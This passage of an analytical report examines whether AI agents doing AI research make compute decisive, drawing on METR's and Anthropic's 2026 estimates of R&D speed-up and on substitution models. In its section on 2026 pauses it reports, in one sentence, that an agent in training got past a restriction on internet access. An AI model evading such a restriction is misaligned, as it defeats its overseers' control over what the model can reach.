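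Narayanan's formula can also be used to compare the size of the benefit. Suppose the leading country uses AI in 3.5% of work hours and makes those hours 25% more productive, for a gain of about 0.9%. The follower has a weaker model that makes each hour only 20% more productive, but it uses the model in 7% of hours and gains 1.4%. To match that, the leader's model would have to make each hour 40% more productive. Wider use can make up for a weaker model here because small gains add up across an economy. They don't add up in the same way in a contest that one side wins outright, such as breaking into a system before its owner repairs it.

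A fast adopter doesn't need its own frontier developer for these economic gains, as long as it can keep buying or downloading good models. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) expects China to develop technology comparable to Mythos, which may give other countries more than one supplier of that ability. Depending on a foreign supplier is risky, as the June suspension showed. Open-weight models reduce this risk, because nobody can withdraw a copy a country already has. But if developers stop publishing the weights of their best models, as Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to do, that copy will gradually fall behind.

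## Would AI systems that do AI research make compute decisive again?

A factory can do well with last year's model, but a company trying to build the next frontier model needs the best tools it can get. Its researchers can also adopt a new model fastest, since they have access before anyone outside the company. If AI agents can do much of these researchers' work, the developer with the most chips can run the most agents and get the most research done.

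### Chips as researchers

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Agents already write much of the code. In a few tests, AI systems have also been better than human experts at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark.

An agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces about 4.3 million tokens a day, which cost $86 at the $20 per million assumed earlier. Reading its instructions and earlier work adds to the bill. If output makes up 54% of the bill, as it did for the coding agents running on Kimi K3, the total is about $160 a day. A junior researcher on $350,000 a year costs $1,400 per working day, so the agent is worth running if it does more than about a ninth of the researcher's work.

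Ash could instead sell those tokens to customers. The $160 would help pay for more chips, but they might take 12 to 18 months to arrive. If Ash runs the agent itself, it gets the research now and gives rivals no outputs to distil. Selling its best model would also let Birch rent Ash's agents for its own research. So once agents are good enough, Ash may gain more by keeping its best model inside the company, and having many users could help rivals catch up.

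Anthropic already has better models than it sells. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable one said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they reported for Mythos 5. Such self-reports are unreliable, but even a much smaller difference would give Anthropic's researchers a better tool than competitors can buy.

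According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus puts "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, at the core of its business plan, and the company warns there that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic still needs customers, but in this plan adoption matters mainly because the revenue pays for research compute.

### What the developers report about themselves

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the best-known measure of this change. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised Claude on those tasks, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led them.

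It is also hard to infer how much research speeds up from the share of the work Claude does. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because people have to check its work.

Anthropic also reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

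OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

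In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. In September, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, but not clearly at two.

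### What outside evaluators found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then examined the question with access to Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

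METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. This may be because Anthropic was catching up with rivals, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

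80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports a similar objection from Toby Ord, that Mythos came from a much larger training run and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If that explains part of the rise, the underlying speed-up is also about 1.4.

| Estimate | Speed-up over the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's models on its internal index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
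| The same index with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord's reading of the index | about 1.4 |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR had not relied mainly on the index. That is true but hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, Anthropic has methods that rivals have not yet worked out.

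METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Staff reports of feeling much more productive are weaker evidence for this, as METR (2026) itself argued in May when it criticised the small sample and question framing of Anthropic's earlier survey. The timing is better evidence, because the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

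Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes two years of progress happen in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed the threshold.

### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

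Researchers propose ideas and write code, and chips run the tests. Suppose Ash's agents produce ten times as many ideas but Ash gets no more chips for testing. If every idea needs a full test, Ash makes no more discoveries than before. If the agents can rule out bad ideas by thinking harder, or learn as much from smaller tests, their labour can replace some of the missing compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of labour to compute when compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour. A common formula for the pace of discovery, $P$, is

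$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is compute for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. When $\sigma = 1$, the formula becomes $P = \sqrt{LK}$. The table shows what happens if only labour increases.

| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
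| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, Ash could at most double its pace by adding agents. With an elasticity of 2, better agents could speed up research enormously, and each improvement would help produce the next.

Nobody knows how easily compute and research labour can replace each other. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from data on four AI developers. Labour and compute seemed to replace each other easily when the economists counted all research compute, but hardly at all when they counted how many frontier-sized experiments it could run.

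In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes an elasticity of 1 to work out what METR's finding implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If larger training runs and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four while training compute grows as before requires three units from better methods. With the same compute for experiments, tripling the pace of progress from better methods takes nine times the labour, because that pace grows with the square root of labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

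Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but the match is weak support for it. Staff may exaggerate, and her estimate assumes that Anthropic did not speed up its spending on experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is separate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive would also give them more chips. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

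$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

If labour and compute both grow tenfold, labour speeds up progress 3.5-fold and compute 2.8-fold. AI's share of the combined gain is then 55% on a log scale. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives 44%, so Tadepalli concludes that AI itself explains less than half of the acceleration.

Anthropic's accounts make this plausible. In the first half of 2026, it spent at least five times as much on compute for purposes other than serving customers as it had a year earlier. If its compute for experiments grew as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that compute alone made software progress 2.1 times as fast. That is an upper estimate, because some of the money went on training runs and higher prices, and Anthropic's compute had already been growing quickly before the acceleration. Chips are also scarce, so the company may not have been able to give its researchers as many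 as Tadepalli assumes.

Whether the gain comes mostly from better agents or from more experiments matters less for the contest between developers, because both run on chips. It matters more for a follower, which could get some of the gain from better agents by renting or distilling a good model, but couldn't get the gain from experiments that way.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the best reason to think that a developer with few chips can still make discoveries. He listed 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the original experiments. A team with only eight H100 chips could have developed about half of these methods. Running at full speed, those chips could repeat in under 90 minutes every experiment in the paper that introduced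 the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A quarter of the methods needed almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, but some of these still needed many chips to test. Testing ZeRO, which divides a model's training across chips, required hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

For the other methods, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will take $10^{24}$ operations, or about 12 days on 1,000 H100s. Leading Chinese developers have far more chips than that, so Barnett thinks export controls are unlikely to slow their algorithmic progress.

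But Barnett counted only published successes. If one idea in 20 works and each needs a similar test, the same 1,000 chips would need about eight months per success. His totals also leave out much of the later work of checking that a method still works in a large model. Developers with more chips have an advantage in that work, and also when agents can propose ideas faster than anyone can test them. Barnett also left out post-training, where reinforcement learning experiments can use a great deal of inference.

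### Reasons to doubt a runaway lead

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that progress in released models alone can be seen as steady apart from a single jump at Mythos. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration clearer and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

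Naam wrote before METR published its evidence, which has changed the minds of some informed people. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong.

METR's result still applies only to well-specified tasks, where a program or a model can grade the answer, and not to tasks such as choosing which research programme to pursue for the next year. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although the evaluators saw signs that agents would soon contribute more on their own. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's curve and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first quarter of tasks, which is unlikely.

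METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more data, so it has little confidence in this finding.

### The effect of the 2026 pauses

Safety problems have already interrupted this work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access. That pause also covered evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

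Research agents need tools, so a pause like that stops their research as well as the training. The loss is greater when progress is fast. At twice the old pace, a two-week pause loses as much progress as a month-long one would have before. A developer that relies on agents therefore has more to lose from a security failure than one whose researchers could carry on without them.

The pauses don't seem to have erased anyone's lead. Anthropic finished training two of its unreleased models between August and October, and a pause of a few weeks is short compared with a follower's lag of four months or more. A long pause would matter more, but thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Tadepalli thinks his result supports rules that limit research compute, because they would hold back experiments as well as agents.

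### What this would mean for developers with few chips

Suppose Birch has a tenth of Ash's chips but half as many researchers, since people are easier to get than chips. Once agents do the research, Birch also has only a tenth of Ash's labour, because agents run on chips. The formula above then gives Birch's pace of discovery as a share of Ash's.

| Elasticity | People do the research | Agents do the research |
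|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 10% |
| 1 | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |

Birch loses the advantage of its people whatever the elasticity. The table assumes that both companies have equally good agents and that ten times the resources produce ten times the discoveries. In practice, some of Ash's agents would duplicate each other's work. If doubling all its resources made Ash only 1.5 times as fast, Birch would work at about 26% of Ash's pace even with agents doing the research.

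Birch can also copy Ash's discoveries, unless Ash keeps its best model and its methods to itself. If Ash released each model six months after starting to use it, Birch's rented agents would always be at least six months behind Ash's own. Birch would do best to look for methods that need little compute to test, as many of those on Barnett's list did.

If agents remain assistants, Birch's researchers keep most of their value. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, Ash gains little from its extra agents, but Birch is still held back by having fewer chips to run tests. Birch's position is worst if agents can replace both people and many experiments, because each improvement in Ash's agents would then speed up the next.

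A growing lag would be the clearest public sign of that. If Ash moves at twice the old pace and Birch keeps the old pace, Birch falls another six months behind every year, so a six-month lag grows to a year. But in July 2026, about nine months into Anthropic's acceleration, the lag of leading open-weight models was shorter than for most of 2025. Either the followers sped up too or Anthropic's gains had not yet reached the models it released.
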